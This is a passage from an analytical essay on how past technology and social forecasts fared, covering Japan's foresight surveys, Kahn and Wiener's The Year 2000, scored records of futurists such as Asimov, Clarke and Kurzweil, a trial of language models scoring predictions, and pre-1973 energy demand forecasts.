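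Readers of the English version of Yokoo's article could easily overestimate how many forecasts failed for the same reason as the ISDN forecast. It attributes around 30% of the failed topics in the fourth and fifth surveys to a rival technology, but the Japanese original limits that figure to communications topics. Thirty percent of all the failed topics in the fifth survey would be about 91. By NISTEP's counts, only about 20 communications topics from that survey failed, and 30% of those is about six.

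### Squaring the judges' reasons with Wise

The Japanese judges most often blamed failed forecasts on technical problems. Wise found that Americans had predicted inventions better than the effects of those inventions, which suggests problems with their social assumptions. The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of forecasts and different ways of counting.

The Japanese panels mostly chose technologies as their topics, so social assumptions had fewer chances to fail than in Wise's broader sample. The first two surveys had a larger share of social topics and come closer to Wise's pattern.

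Counting failures by cause also understates how often social assumptions were wrong, because the public never gets the chance to reject an invention that nobody manages to build. Suppose that 20 topics out of 100 fail for technical reasons, and that social conditions then block 24% of the other 80, or about 19. Judges would record slightly more technical failures than social ones, although the social assumptions failed more often when tested. Wise's comparison has the opposite bias, because most predicted effects cannot occur unless the invention is built.

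The judges gave reasons only for topics they marked as not realized, so many forecasts that failed for social reasons probably never received an explanation. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that topics about the spread of a technology depend on social conditions, are hard to judge, and often end up as "partly realized". If engineers perfected a device but few people adopted it, the judges could mark the topic "partly realized" without explaining why so few did.

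The judges also assigned their reasons in hindsight, often decades after the forecast. They could easily blame technical difficulty for the absence of something that researchers might have built with more money or public support. Several causes can also act together. For a 1992 forecast that early detection would raise average five-year cancer survival above 70%, the judges cited technical, social and cost problems. Some experts identified such obstacles in advance. In comments on the ninth survey's infrastructure topics, respondents mentioned public budgets and the strength of private land rights, and one wrote repeatedly that money was a greater constraint than technology.

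Finally, the audit doesn't lower a survey's score for developments that nobody listed. Yokoo notes that early panels described many services that people now get through the internet, though without using the word "internet", and warns that the surveys may have missed other important technologies entirely. The audit also omits social changes that the panels missed, including any that made a successful technology matter less.

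The ninth survey's format should make the next comparison easier. Respondents estimated when each technology would first work somewhere in the world and when people in Japan would be using it. They expected about 70% of the topics to be technically possible by 2020 and in use by 2030, with around ten years between the two dates for regenerative medicine, hydrogen and nuclear energy. An auditor in the 2030s will be able to count how many of the technologies that worked were also adopted.

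## The Year 2000, scored after the year 2000

The organisers of Japan's ninth survey asked their experts to rule out world wars and overwhelming disasters. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had ruled out much more in *The Year 2000*, their 1967 book on the last third of the twentieth century, and they listed much of what they left out. Several people have since scored the book's 100 technical forecasts, so readers can compare the forecasts with the book's assumptions about society.

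Kahn, a physicist known for studying nuclear war at RAND, co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. Wiener, a lawyer and political scientist, worked with him there. They contributed to the Commission on the Year 2000, which the sociologist Daniel Bell chaired for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A short version of their work appeared in *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the academy's journal, *Daedalus*.

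### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen long-term trends, including economic growth, the spread of education, the growth of cities and an increasingly secular culture. They combined these with projections of population and output into a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". This involved some judgment as well as extrapolation. They wrote that extending the population growth of the time would give 7.2 billion people in 2000, but their surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion. The actual number was about 6.1 billion.

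*The Year 2000* acknowledged that history brings surprises. It looked back over 1900 to 1933 and 1933 to 1966, and concluded that nobody at the start of either period would have predicted most of its major events. Its forecast nevertheless left out war, revolution, depression, a revival of fascism and a China growing by 10% a year, among other things.

A projection like this can be the most likely single future and still be unlikely. Suppose there are twenty possible surprises, each independent and with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Kahn and Wiener recognised this problem and wrote that often no course of events seems more probable than the rest. They recommended the projection to sceptical readers mainly as a standard of comparison.

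### How the 100 innovations scored

The list of innovations ranges from lasers to artificial moons that would light cities at night. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to rate every item. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. The judges worked independently, using five grades:

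| Grade | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not Yet | Has not happened but might |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | "What were they thinking?" |

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was strict enough that a forecast graded "Okay" by seven judges and "Not Yet" by one would average 2.125 and fail. The grades also combined whether something happened with how impressive it was to foresee it, so an easily impressed judge could cause a doubtful forecast to pass.

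The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

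Albright also grouped the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, while no other field, including transport, health, defence and lifestyle, did better than about 50%. Albright suggests this is because computing and communication equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends. This is plausible, but aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years by then, and airliners soon stopped getting faster. Forecasters could not tell from a long record of improvement alone which trends would last.

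The futurist Andy Hines, surprised by Albright's low figure, graded the 100 items strictly and got a result only slightly higher. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Mullins's team also drew on the book, among other sources, but applied a different rule.

None of these scores measures how much skill the forecasts required. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Large companies already used computers by then, so it may have been fairly easy to forecast that their use in business would become pervasive.

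### Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident

Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each of the 100 items, one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, a score of 45 shows extreme overconfidence. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review of experiments in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer were right 70 to 80% of the time.

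Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95% of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving. If a great likelihood is anything from 65 to 90%, they should have expected at least 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%, of the innovations to arrive.

Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because of the book's shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between

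1/(1 + 5) ≈ 17% and 5/(5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter one, each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83%. But "less likely" might have described the shorter list only as a whole, and some of its items might have been more likely than some on the main list. In that case, the argument supports high confidence in most of the main list, but not a minimum of 83% for every item.

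Counting Hines's near misses as successes raises the total to 74%, which is consistent with the milder reading but still well short of 90%. Many of the 100 forecasts also relied on the same assumptions, such as continued growth in research spending, so one wrong assumption could make a whole group fail. The low score is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it would be if the forecasts were independent.

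A more basic objection is that Kahn and Wiener wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Kahn also said in a lecture at Tufts University, recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Herman Kahn*, that researchers did not yet do such studies well enough for people to trust them for guidance. Muehlhauser replies that the book contains hundreds of statements that most naturally read as predictions.

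The disclaimer fits the book's scenarios better than its list of innovations. In *Daedalus*, Kahn and Wiener introduced the same 100 items as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur". They also said they had included the last fifty partly to show how easily anyone could produce such a list, which suggests they had not weighed each one carefully. Readers could easily miss the disclaimer. A newspaper report from August 1967, archived in Papers Past, presented the innovations simply as "likely in the next 33 years". In *The Year 2000?*, the historian of religion Martin Marty recalls that the framework of Kahn and Wiener's book shaped some of his writing for decades.

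### What stopped the failed innovations

The economist John Kay reviewed Kahn and Wiener's list in the late 1990s, in *The future is not what it used to be*, and found much the same pattern as Albright. They had been right about fax machines, electronic banking and pocket telephones, but mostly wrong about transport, power and everyday life. Kay gives a specific reason for only one of the failures, automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible "but we don't want them".

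| Forecast | Main obstacle | Kind of assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Long human hibernation, programmed dreams | Nobody knew how to do it | Technical |
| Undersea colonies | Cost, with little reason to live there | Technical and cultural |
| Permanent lunar bases | Cost, and governments' unwillingness to pay | Technical and institutional |
| Giant supersonic airliners | Fuel costs and limits on noise | Technical and institutional |
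| Excavation with nuclear explosives | Fallout, treaties and public opposition | Institutional |
| Automated shops | Lack of demand, according to Kay | Cultural |

The forecast of nuclear excavation failed for a reason other than scientific obstacles, cost or lack of demand. American and Soviet engineers did move earth with nuclear explosions, but the fallout made the method unacceptable for most purposes. Albright's judges rated the forecast among the four worst, alongside human hibernation, which nobody could do. A very low rating therefore doesn't show that a forecast's technical assumption was wrong.

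Lack of demand is also hard to establish. Shoppers have accepted self-service tills since Kay wrote, so they may have disliked the machines of the 1990s more than automation itself. Kahn and Wiener's mention of "widespread use of paper clothes" is a clearer case of misjudged demand. Paper dresses were fashionable in America at the time, but people soon went back to cloth.

Some of Kay's criticisms are too harsh. Kay counts nuclear power among the disappointments because fossil fuels still produced most electricity. But the item on Kahn and Wiener's list was only "widespread use of nuclear reactors for power", and by 2000 reactors produced about a sixth of the world's electricity. Kay also says Kahn and Wiener expected terminals connected to a huge central computer instead of personal computers. Their list included both shared computers that homes and businesses would pay for by use and home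 computers that would run the household.

The idea of a shared computer was common at the time. In the same issue of Daedalus, Bell expected a national "computer-utility system" with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices. He carried over the institutional assumption that a central supplier would sell computing much as utilities sold electricity. Japan's experts made a similar assumption about telephone companies when they forecast a worldwide ISDN network.

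Kay saw the general mistake as assuming that progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would continue at its earlier pace. The surprise-free method made that mistake more likely, because it treated continued progress as the normal case in every field. The method worked well for electronics, where rapid progress did continue.

### The society around the innovations

Albright's judges scored only the innovations. Kahn and Wiener also made assumptions about countries, economies, work and resources, some of which they stated openly.

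| Subject | Assumption about 2000 | Stated? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | It exists, with 350 million people | Only through its place in tables and a general rule about frontiers | Failed |
| Largest economies | The leading powers of the 1960s still lead | Yes | Largely held, apart from the Soviet Union |
| American output | Near the top of a range reaching almost $4,000 billion | Yes | Too high, but within the range |
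| China | It does not grow by 10% a year | Yes | Failed |
| Working hours | Americans work much less | Yes | Failed |
| Women's roles | Women's jobs are mainly a supplement to men's | Mostly no | Failed |
| Raw materials | Rich countries depend on them less | Yes | Partly held |

These rows are too few and too selectively chosen to give a failure rate, but they show that an assumption could be wrong even when the forecast stated it openly.

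Kahn and Wiener's table for 2000 lists the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia as "early postindustrial" countries, but none of the three existed by then. In the Daedalus article, they made the general assumption that "old" nations, meaning those that had existed more or less continuously since the First World War, would have few and minor frontier changes, if any, because of political stability or inertia. They offered no separate argument that the Soviet state would survive.

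Kahn and Wiener also described eight alternatives to the main projection, including some in which the communist movement had weakened. But in all of them, they assumed that the ten major powers, including the Soviet Union, would develop more or less as one chart showed. The alternatives varied the strength of communism and the relations between states, but kept the same states. Fabio Andrioni's historical study of the book, *O futuro entre o lazer e a alienação* (2019), helps explain why the Soviet Union seemed to fit these futures. Kahn and Wiener thought that any society focused on economic growth, capitalist or socialist, could become postindustrial.

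The table in *The Year 2000* also had an entry for Pakistan, which then included what is now Bangladesh, and gave it 230 million people. Bangladesh became independent in 1971, four years after the book appeared.

The economic projections were more accurate than the political map. Kahn and Wiener expected Japan and West Germany to rank highest after the two superpowers, followed by France, Britain and China. In 2000, the six largest economies at market exchange rates were the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and China.

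*The Year 2000* was less accurate on growth. It projected American output in 2000 at between just under $1,500 billion and almost $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, with a best estimate close to the top. Output actually grew to about 3.3 times its 1965 level, or roughly $2,300 billion, which was within the range but far below the best estimate. The book underestimated growth in China, where the economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the late 1970s. It had raised that possibility but excluded it as a surprise.

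**Working hours.** Kahn and Wiener wrongly expected working hours to fall faster than post-war trends implied. In 1967 a full-time American worker put in about 2,000 hours a year. According to *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009), a review of predictions about leisure, Kahn and Wiener calculated that this would fall to between 1,700 and 1,900 hours by 2000 if those trends continued. But they thought people would probably begin to take more of their productivity gains as free time, so they used 1,600 hours in one scenario and 1,100 in a "leisure-oriented" one. Veal finds no stated basis for expecting this change.

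According to *Shortage of Leisure*, the most widely used American survey shows full-time hours rising from about 42 a week in 1970 to nearly 44 in 2000. The simple extrapolation was therefore wrong too, but by less than the scenarios were.

Veal suggests that slow growth may explain the failure. Kahn and Wiener appear to have assumed that productivity would rise by 3% a year, for a total gain of 150%, but the actual gain was about 85%. Slow growth can't be the whole explanation, because even with an 85% gain, a worker could have cut 2,000 hours a year to 1,600 and still produced 1.85 × 0.8 = 1.48 times as much as before. Kahn and Wiener were also wrong about what workers would choose, or what employers would offer them.

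**Family and women's roles.** None of the thirteen trends in *The Year 2000* concerned family life or the division of work between men and women. The book's labour-force tables project women's employment, but its picture of daily life seems to have changed less. In Veal's summary, the book suggested that lower-middle-class men might use some of their free time for second jobs, and women for additional paid work. Veal also quotes its suggestion that 70 or 80% of people would become "gentlemen", with time for sport, music and serious study.

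The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 39% in 1965 to 60% in 2000. This also affected the forecast of leisure, because a family with two jobs instead of one could have had less time at home even if hours per worker had fallen somewhat. *Shortage of Leisure* cites a 1999 report by the President's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that American parents had 22 fewer hours a week to spend at home than in 1969 and attributed most of the decrease to women taking paid jobs.

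People in 1967 could imagine women's roles changing. The Daedalus issue included an essay by the anthropologist Margaret Mead on the division of roles. But Bell's introduction quoted Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told a women's political club that housewives in 2000 would probably have a robot maid. Seaborg expected a machine to do the maid's job but assumed there would still be housewives.

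In 1967, Kahn and Wiener expected rich countries to depend less on cheap or convenient raw materials as more people worked in services. In 1973, an Arab oil embargo and a steep rise in oil prices showed how much those countries still depended on imported fuel. By 2000 they needed less oil per unit of output, so the forecast was right about the long-term direction, but the shift had done little to protect them in 1973.

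The Year 2000 includes carbon dioxide in its list of innovations, as one example under an item about changes to, or experiments with, the environment. At a meeting of Bell's commission, the oceanographer Roger Revelle calculated that the air in 2000 would contain about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900, which proved almost exactly right. He said the resulting warming might be a few tenths of a degree or as much as three or four degrees.

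## The records of individual futurists

Albright's judges accepted about 45% of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed. Published success rates for individual futurists range from 3% to 86%, and Ray Kurzweil alone has scores of 7% and 86%. Much of this variation comes from which predictions the scorers chose and how strictly they read them, so it helps to know each scorer's method before asking which assumptions failed.

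### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work to test a common objection to forecasts about AI, that nobody can say much of use about the distant future. Karnofsky wrote in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who were not famous for having been right. He remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it online and took the three names that came up.

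Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with some bearing on technology. It marked each one right, wrong, or ambiguous, a category that included near misses. Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

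| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly expected that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that people would be able to do business from Bali as well as from London, but in 1960 he had imagined factories using fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it.

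One of Asimov's wrong predictions also contains an assumption from his own time. He described a life-size three-dimensional television showing ballet at the World's Fair of 2014. As Karnofsky points out, there was no World's Fair in 2014. New York was holding one when Asimov wrote, and he assumed that the fairs would continue for another fifty years.

Karnofsky considered the overall record "mediocre" but not hopeless. Arb had rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend behind it). Among predictions rated 4 or 5 with a clear outcome, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky found Asimov's results impressive and Heinlein's very poor, but admitted that there is no agreed standard for a good score. Leech (2022), writing for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reached much the same verdict.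 Leech also recalls often smirking at an old claim, then realising that it had come true under a different name, so a less careful scorer could have marked such claims wrong.

Arb also separated predictions about technology alone from those about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the technology predictions from each writer's total gives a comparison that Karnofsky does not make:

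| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers predicted technologies better than their social effects. This agrees with Wise's finding about inventions and their effects, and with *Futurism's Track Record*, which concludes that futurists show little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of technologies. As with Wise's finding, this comparison calls for caution, because a prediction about a technology's effects usually can't come true unless the technology also arrives.

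### From 7% to 86% for Ray Kurzweil

The software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher audit in 2022. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, read their predictions as written, and did not score predictions that something "may" happen. Kurzweil got 4 of 59 right (7%). The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997). Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, got 8 of 79 right (10%) in the introduction and first chapter of *Futurewise* (1998).

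Luu's list of Kurzweil predictions came from Wikipedia. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the list to support the claim that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time. That figure comes from Kurzweil's own *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which scored 147 predictions for 2009, whereas the Wikipedia list also included many for 2019. Luu's figure and Kurzweil's therefore cover different sets of predictions.

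Volunteers had also assessed two sets of Kurzweil's predictions, and Karnofsky summarises their results:

| Scorer | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 78% correct, another 8% "essentially correct" |
| Volunteers, 2013 | For 2009 | About as many at least weakly true as at least weakly false |
| Volunteers, 2020 | For 2019 | 52% of ratings "false"; nearly three false or weakly false for each true or weakly true |
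| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% correct |

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a few years. These predictions account for only eight percentage points of the score he gave himself, so leniency about dates cannot explain most of the difference from Luu's score, and leniency about what the predictions meant matters more.

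One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 began "Cables are disappearing" and said that computer components would communicate by short-distance wireless. Kurzweil marked it correct because Bluetooth and Wi-Fi were spreading and he had not said that cables would already be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables were still far from disappearing in 2022. "Partly right" would be fairer than either mark. Kurzweil has the better reading of the opening words, which describe a change under way, but the prediction also listed displays among the wireless components, and most people still connected theirs with a cable in 2009.

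Kurzweil is less convincing about his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses, which he also marked correct partly because soldiers used them. Luu objects that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use cannot confirm a prediction about the future. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) makes a similar complaint about his 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010, which he could defend as technically correct because so many were embedded in other things.

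Luu's rule is also strict in requiring every part of a prediction to be right. If a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true, all three will come true only about 34% of the time (0.7³). Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because it required both, although neural networks were in wide use by then. Luu does not always keep to the literal wording, however. Kaku predicted that people would speak to their appliances and that the appliances would answer, and Luu marked this wrong because Luu thought it implied that everyone would do so.

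### Luu's objections to the Arb audit

Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky made the science-fiction writers look better than they were. Luu argues that Karnofsky should have counted near misses as failures instead of leaving them out of the success rates. Counting every ambiguous case in the first table above as a failure lowers the rates by three to ten percentage points, which still leaves them far above Luu's scores for Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon.

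A more serious objection is that some of the statements Arb marked right were not predictions. Luu's examples include several questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, and a statement that something "may well" happen. Others were only claims that an existing trend would continue. In its public spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions, Arb also marked as right a statement that people should start worrying about the values of military robots, which it described in a note as "almost too vague to mean anything". Another statement it marked right was that technology will bring more leisure and the future will be fun.

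Luu also disputes Karnofsky's use of the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil. Karnofsky totalled all the votes, but volunteers chose which predictions to rate, so some predictions counted for more than others. Luu instead averaged the votes on each prediction, on a scale from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false". Only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average that rounded to "true", while 32 rounded to "false". This method has its own bias, because disagreement pulls averages towards the middle. If seven volunteers vote "true" and three vote "false", the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true".

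Karnofsky anticipated part of this criticism by publishing the full lists and inviting readers to judge the difficulty for themselves. Arb offered $5 for each cell it corrected. Luu accepts that this offer, together with Arb's own checks, is one way to deal with unreliable scorers. But the offer and the checks do not settle whether questions and "may" statements should be counted.

Luu attributes good forecasting mainly to deep knowledge of a subject. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, scored about 50% on predictions about software, mostly five to ten years ahead. However, Luu chose Yegge from memory as someone with a good record. Wise used a much larger sample, without selecting people for success, and found at best a weak link between expertise and accuracy.

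### Growth in every field

Many of Kurzweil's wrong forecasts rested on the technical assumption that exponential growth would continue in almost every field he considered. His own stated rule is narrower. He says that fields grow exponentially once they become "information technologies", as medicine has but razors have not.

The assumption failed for life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to the human lifespan every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Even the worldwide rate would have had to more than triple within a decade to meet his forecast. Part of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which is little guide to how long the longest-lived people can live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to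 2029.

Computers did keep getting cheaper and more powerful, though single processors stopped speeding up at their old rate. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one grader thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Kurzweil was wrong partly because he expected bodies, roads and classrooms to change as quickly as computing.

Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become cheaper, but he was wrong that households would install large numbers of them. He had assumed that people would buy much more of something because it cost less. He also expected the largest telecommunications companies to dominate the world, much as Japan's experts had expected telephone companies to run the global data network.

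The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought most earlier forecasters had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technological change. He therefore looked for technologies they had underrated and settled on space travel. In 1981 he expected many space colonies to exist by about 2010. His criticism of earlier forecasters may have been fair, but he could not use it to identify which technologies would advance quickly.

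### Whose values, and who pays

In *Looking Forward* (1969), Jacque Fresco argued that one can predict the future by starting from the values people will hold. Luu points out that Fresco never explained how to discover those values and gave future people his own. They would be unselfish, scientific in their private lives and free of guilt about sex. They would not need money, and they would need no law against murder because society would no longer condition anyone to kill.

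Kaempffert assumed that Jane Dobson would live as most married women did in 1950. Fresco made a more unusual cultural assumption, that most people would change a great deal and come to agree with him. He also relied on behaviourism, a school of psychology then in fashion, to explain how society would train people out of bad conduct. Many of his other predictions depended on people adopting his values, so if he was wrong about that, those predictions could fail too. Luu found no correct predictions among those of Fresco's that had come due.

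Asimov expected automation to take away most jobs and leave people suffering from what he called "the disease of boredom", according to Scientific American. He assumed that people without work would still have enough to live on, since otherwise boredom would not be their main problem. Vice suggests that he was extrapolating from the relatively strong social programmes of his day, and points out that neither the safety net nor the "society of enforced leisure" appeared.

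### Fifteen of Clarke's misses

The first 41 rows of Arb's spreadsheet, which are in alphabetical order, contain 20 predictions marked right, 6 ambiguous and 15 wrong. The table groups the 15 wrong predictions by the assumption that seems to have contributed most to each error.

| Assumption that failed | Misses | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 12 | Anti-death hormones; robot companions; programmers retraining because computers write programs; fish farms feeding a growing world; flying cars; cars that never need a tune-up; surgery from the other side of the world; nearly all freight going by air; experiences fed straight into the brain; ordinary passengers flying at Mach 2; IMAX remaining unsuitable for feature films; space medicine as the most elite speciality |
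| Institutional | 2 | A huge market in human organs; longer games and seasons with smaller sports teams |
| Cultural | 1 | Clubs that seek near-death experiences |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Noise rules held back supersonic flight, medical licensing complicates surgery across borders, and space medicine depends on how much governments spend on space. Counting those three as institutional would give nine technical, five institutional and one cultural. Some of Arb's marks are also debatable. Fish farms now produce about half the fish people eat, and computers did begin to write programs, though too late for Clarke's date of 2019.

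The count is only an illustration, because the rows are not a random sample. Thirty-six of them come from one 1986 book, and five come from a single sentence about robots' jobs. Arb also left out predictions unrelated to technology, which makes technical failures more likely to dominate.

Even so, the subject of a prediction is a poor guide to which assumption made it fail. Arb classed ten of the 41 predictions as about technology and culture, and marked five of those wrong. Two of the five, about IMAX and space medicine, seem to have failed mainly for technical reasons. So the writers' lower scores on social subjects don't by themselves show that their social assumptions were worse.

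### What Wells missed in 1901

H. G. Wells scored much better than any of these writers. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* summarises a 2007 article by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, on Wells's *Anticipations* (1901). Crabtree judged about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". Wells expected most people to travel in independent road vehicles, with only heavy freight going by rail. He overestimated the growth of New York, expecting its metropolitan area to reach 40 million people. It had about 19 million when Crabtree wrote.

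Some of Wells's social predictions were good too. He foresaw fewer marriages, more childless couples and the spread of English as a world language. But he expected a form of Unitarian Protestantism to become the dominant faith and did not foresee the rise of other world religions. He also seems never to have considered that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men.

A score based on Wells's stated predictions would count his mistake about religion, which was an explicit claim, but would leave out his mistake about women, which was an assumption carried over from his own time. He could therefore get credit for foreseeing changes in marriage while leaving the division of paid work between men and women as he knew it.

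### Scoring with language models

Arb's audit took about eight person-weeks. Jonny Spicer, of the forecasting organisation Sage, ran the trial of o1 on an Asimov article to see whether language models could do part of that work. He wanted to make it practical to check many more people's records (Spicer, 2025, *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*).

An older model, GPT-4o, found from 6 to 17 predictions in the article on different runs, while o1's count varied less, from 12 to 17. In the run Spicer reported, o1 and Arb agreed on seven predictions, only half of the 14 that Arb had taken from the article. The ten matched predictions are also too few to measure agreement well. By a standard calculation, seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

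Newer models might do much better, but some limits would remain. Collecting the texts took Arb five of its eight person-weeks, and Spicer did not try to automate that step. The trial also left out the difficulty ratings and the division into technology, economy and culture, which matter most for studying assumptions. Agreement with Arb is an uncertain measure of accuracy, since Luu disputes many of Arb's marks. The models generally scored Asimov more harshly than Arb had, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer to Arb's scores. If Arb was too lenient, that adjustment would have made the models more lenient.

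## Forecasts of population, work and energy, where the assumption is a number

Asimov and Kurzweil rarely wrote down what they assumed about the rest of the world, so later readers have had to infer it. Forecasters of population, employment and energy have to state more of their assumptions, because their calculations need a number such as a birth rate, a rate of economic growth or the share of women in work. Government statisticians later measure the same quantities.

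Population projections are the simplest example. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, list four inputs: a starting population and assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration. *Don't Panic*, by Stevenson, Clark and colleagues, explains that demographers apply a year's rates to each age group to get the next year's population, then repeat this until the target date.

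Anyone who later knows the true rates can divide the error into two parts. Let *F*(*a*) be the forecast made with the assumed rate, *F*(*a\**) the same calculation with the rate that statisticians later measured, and *Y* the outcome. Then

*Y* − *F*(*a*) = [*F*(*a\**) − *F*(*a*)] + [*Y* − *F*(*a\**)].

The first bracket is the error caused by the assumption. The second is the error from bad data, faulty arithmetic or anything the calculation left out. Official statistics are usually enough to estimate both roughly, even if nobody has rerun the original model.

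Some assumptions are still not expressed as numbers. The U.S. Energy Information Administration publishes the oil prices and economic growth it assumes in its projections, but its main projection also generally assumes that current laws and regulations will continue.

### Ascher and assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that accuracy depended mainly on a forecast's core assumptions, the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend would develop. The choice of method mattered less, because forecasters use a method only to work out what follows from those beliefs.

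Ascher also found that forecasters kept using core assumptions after new evidence had made them outdated, which he called *assumption drag*. He attributed this partly to specialisation. An energy specialist has to borrow a population forecast from someone else, and it may be out of date by the time the energy forecast appears. Lane (1977) reports in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* that energy forecasters usually took their population and economic projections from other groups.

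Specialists can also have good reasons to wait. One or two unusual years may be the start of a new trend or a temporary disturbance, and the data look the same in either case.

Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's study, and a more recent test suggests that wrong assumptions are part of the reason. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) compared forecasts of German output with the assumptions behind them. More than 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. But correcting every assumption would have reduced the typical error by only about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. These were annual forecasts, and assumptions have more time to go wrong over several decades.

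### Energy demand before the oil embargo

In December 1972, Walter Dupree and James West of the US Department of the Interior forecast that the United States would use about 192 quads of energy in 2000 (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), which required growth of 3.6% a year. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) identifies this as the last official forecast for 2000 before the 1973 oil embargo. Actual use was about 98 quads, roughly half the forecast.

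Other forecasters used different methods and made much the same mistake. Lane's review includes these forecasts, some of them from the months after the embargo:

| Method or scenario | Assumption about demand | Quads in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up 27 separate uses of energy | Past trends continue, with some allowance for saturation | 177 |
| Estimating the most energy people could use | Demand grows to that limit | 187 |
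| Dupree and West's analysis by fuel and sector | The conditions of 1972 continue | 192 |
| National Petroleum Council's projection | No major political or economic change | 200 |
| Ford Foundation, "historical growth" | Habits of energy use continue | 185 |
| Ford Foundation, "technical fix" | The country makes a determined effort to save energy | 118 |
| Ford Foundation, "zero energy growth" | People break with their accustomed way of living | 100 |

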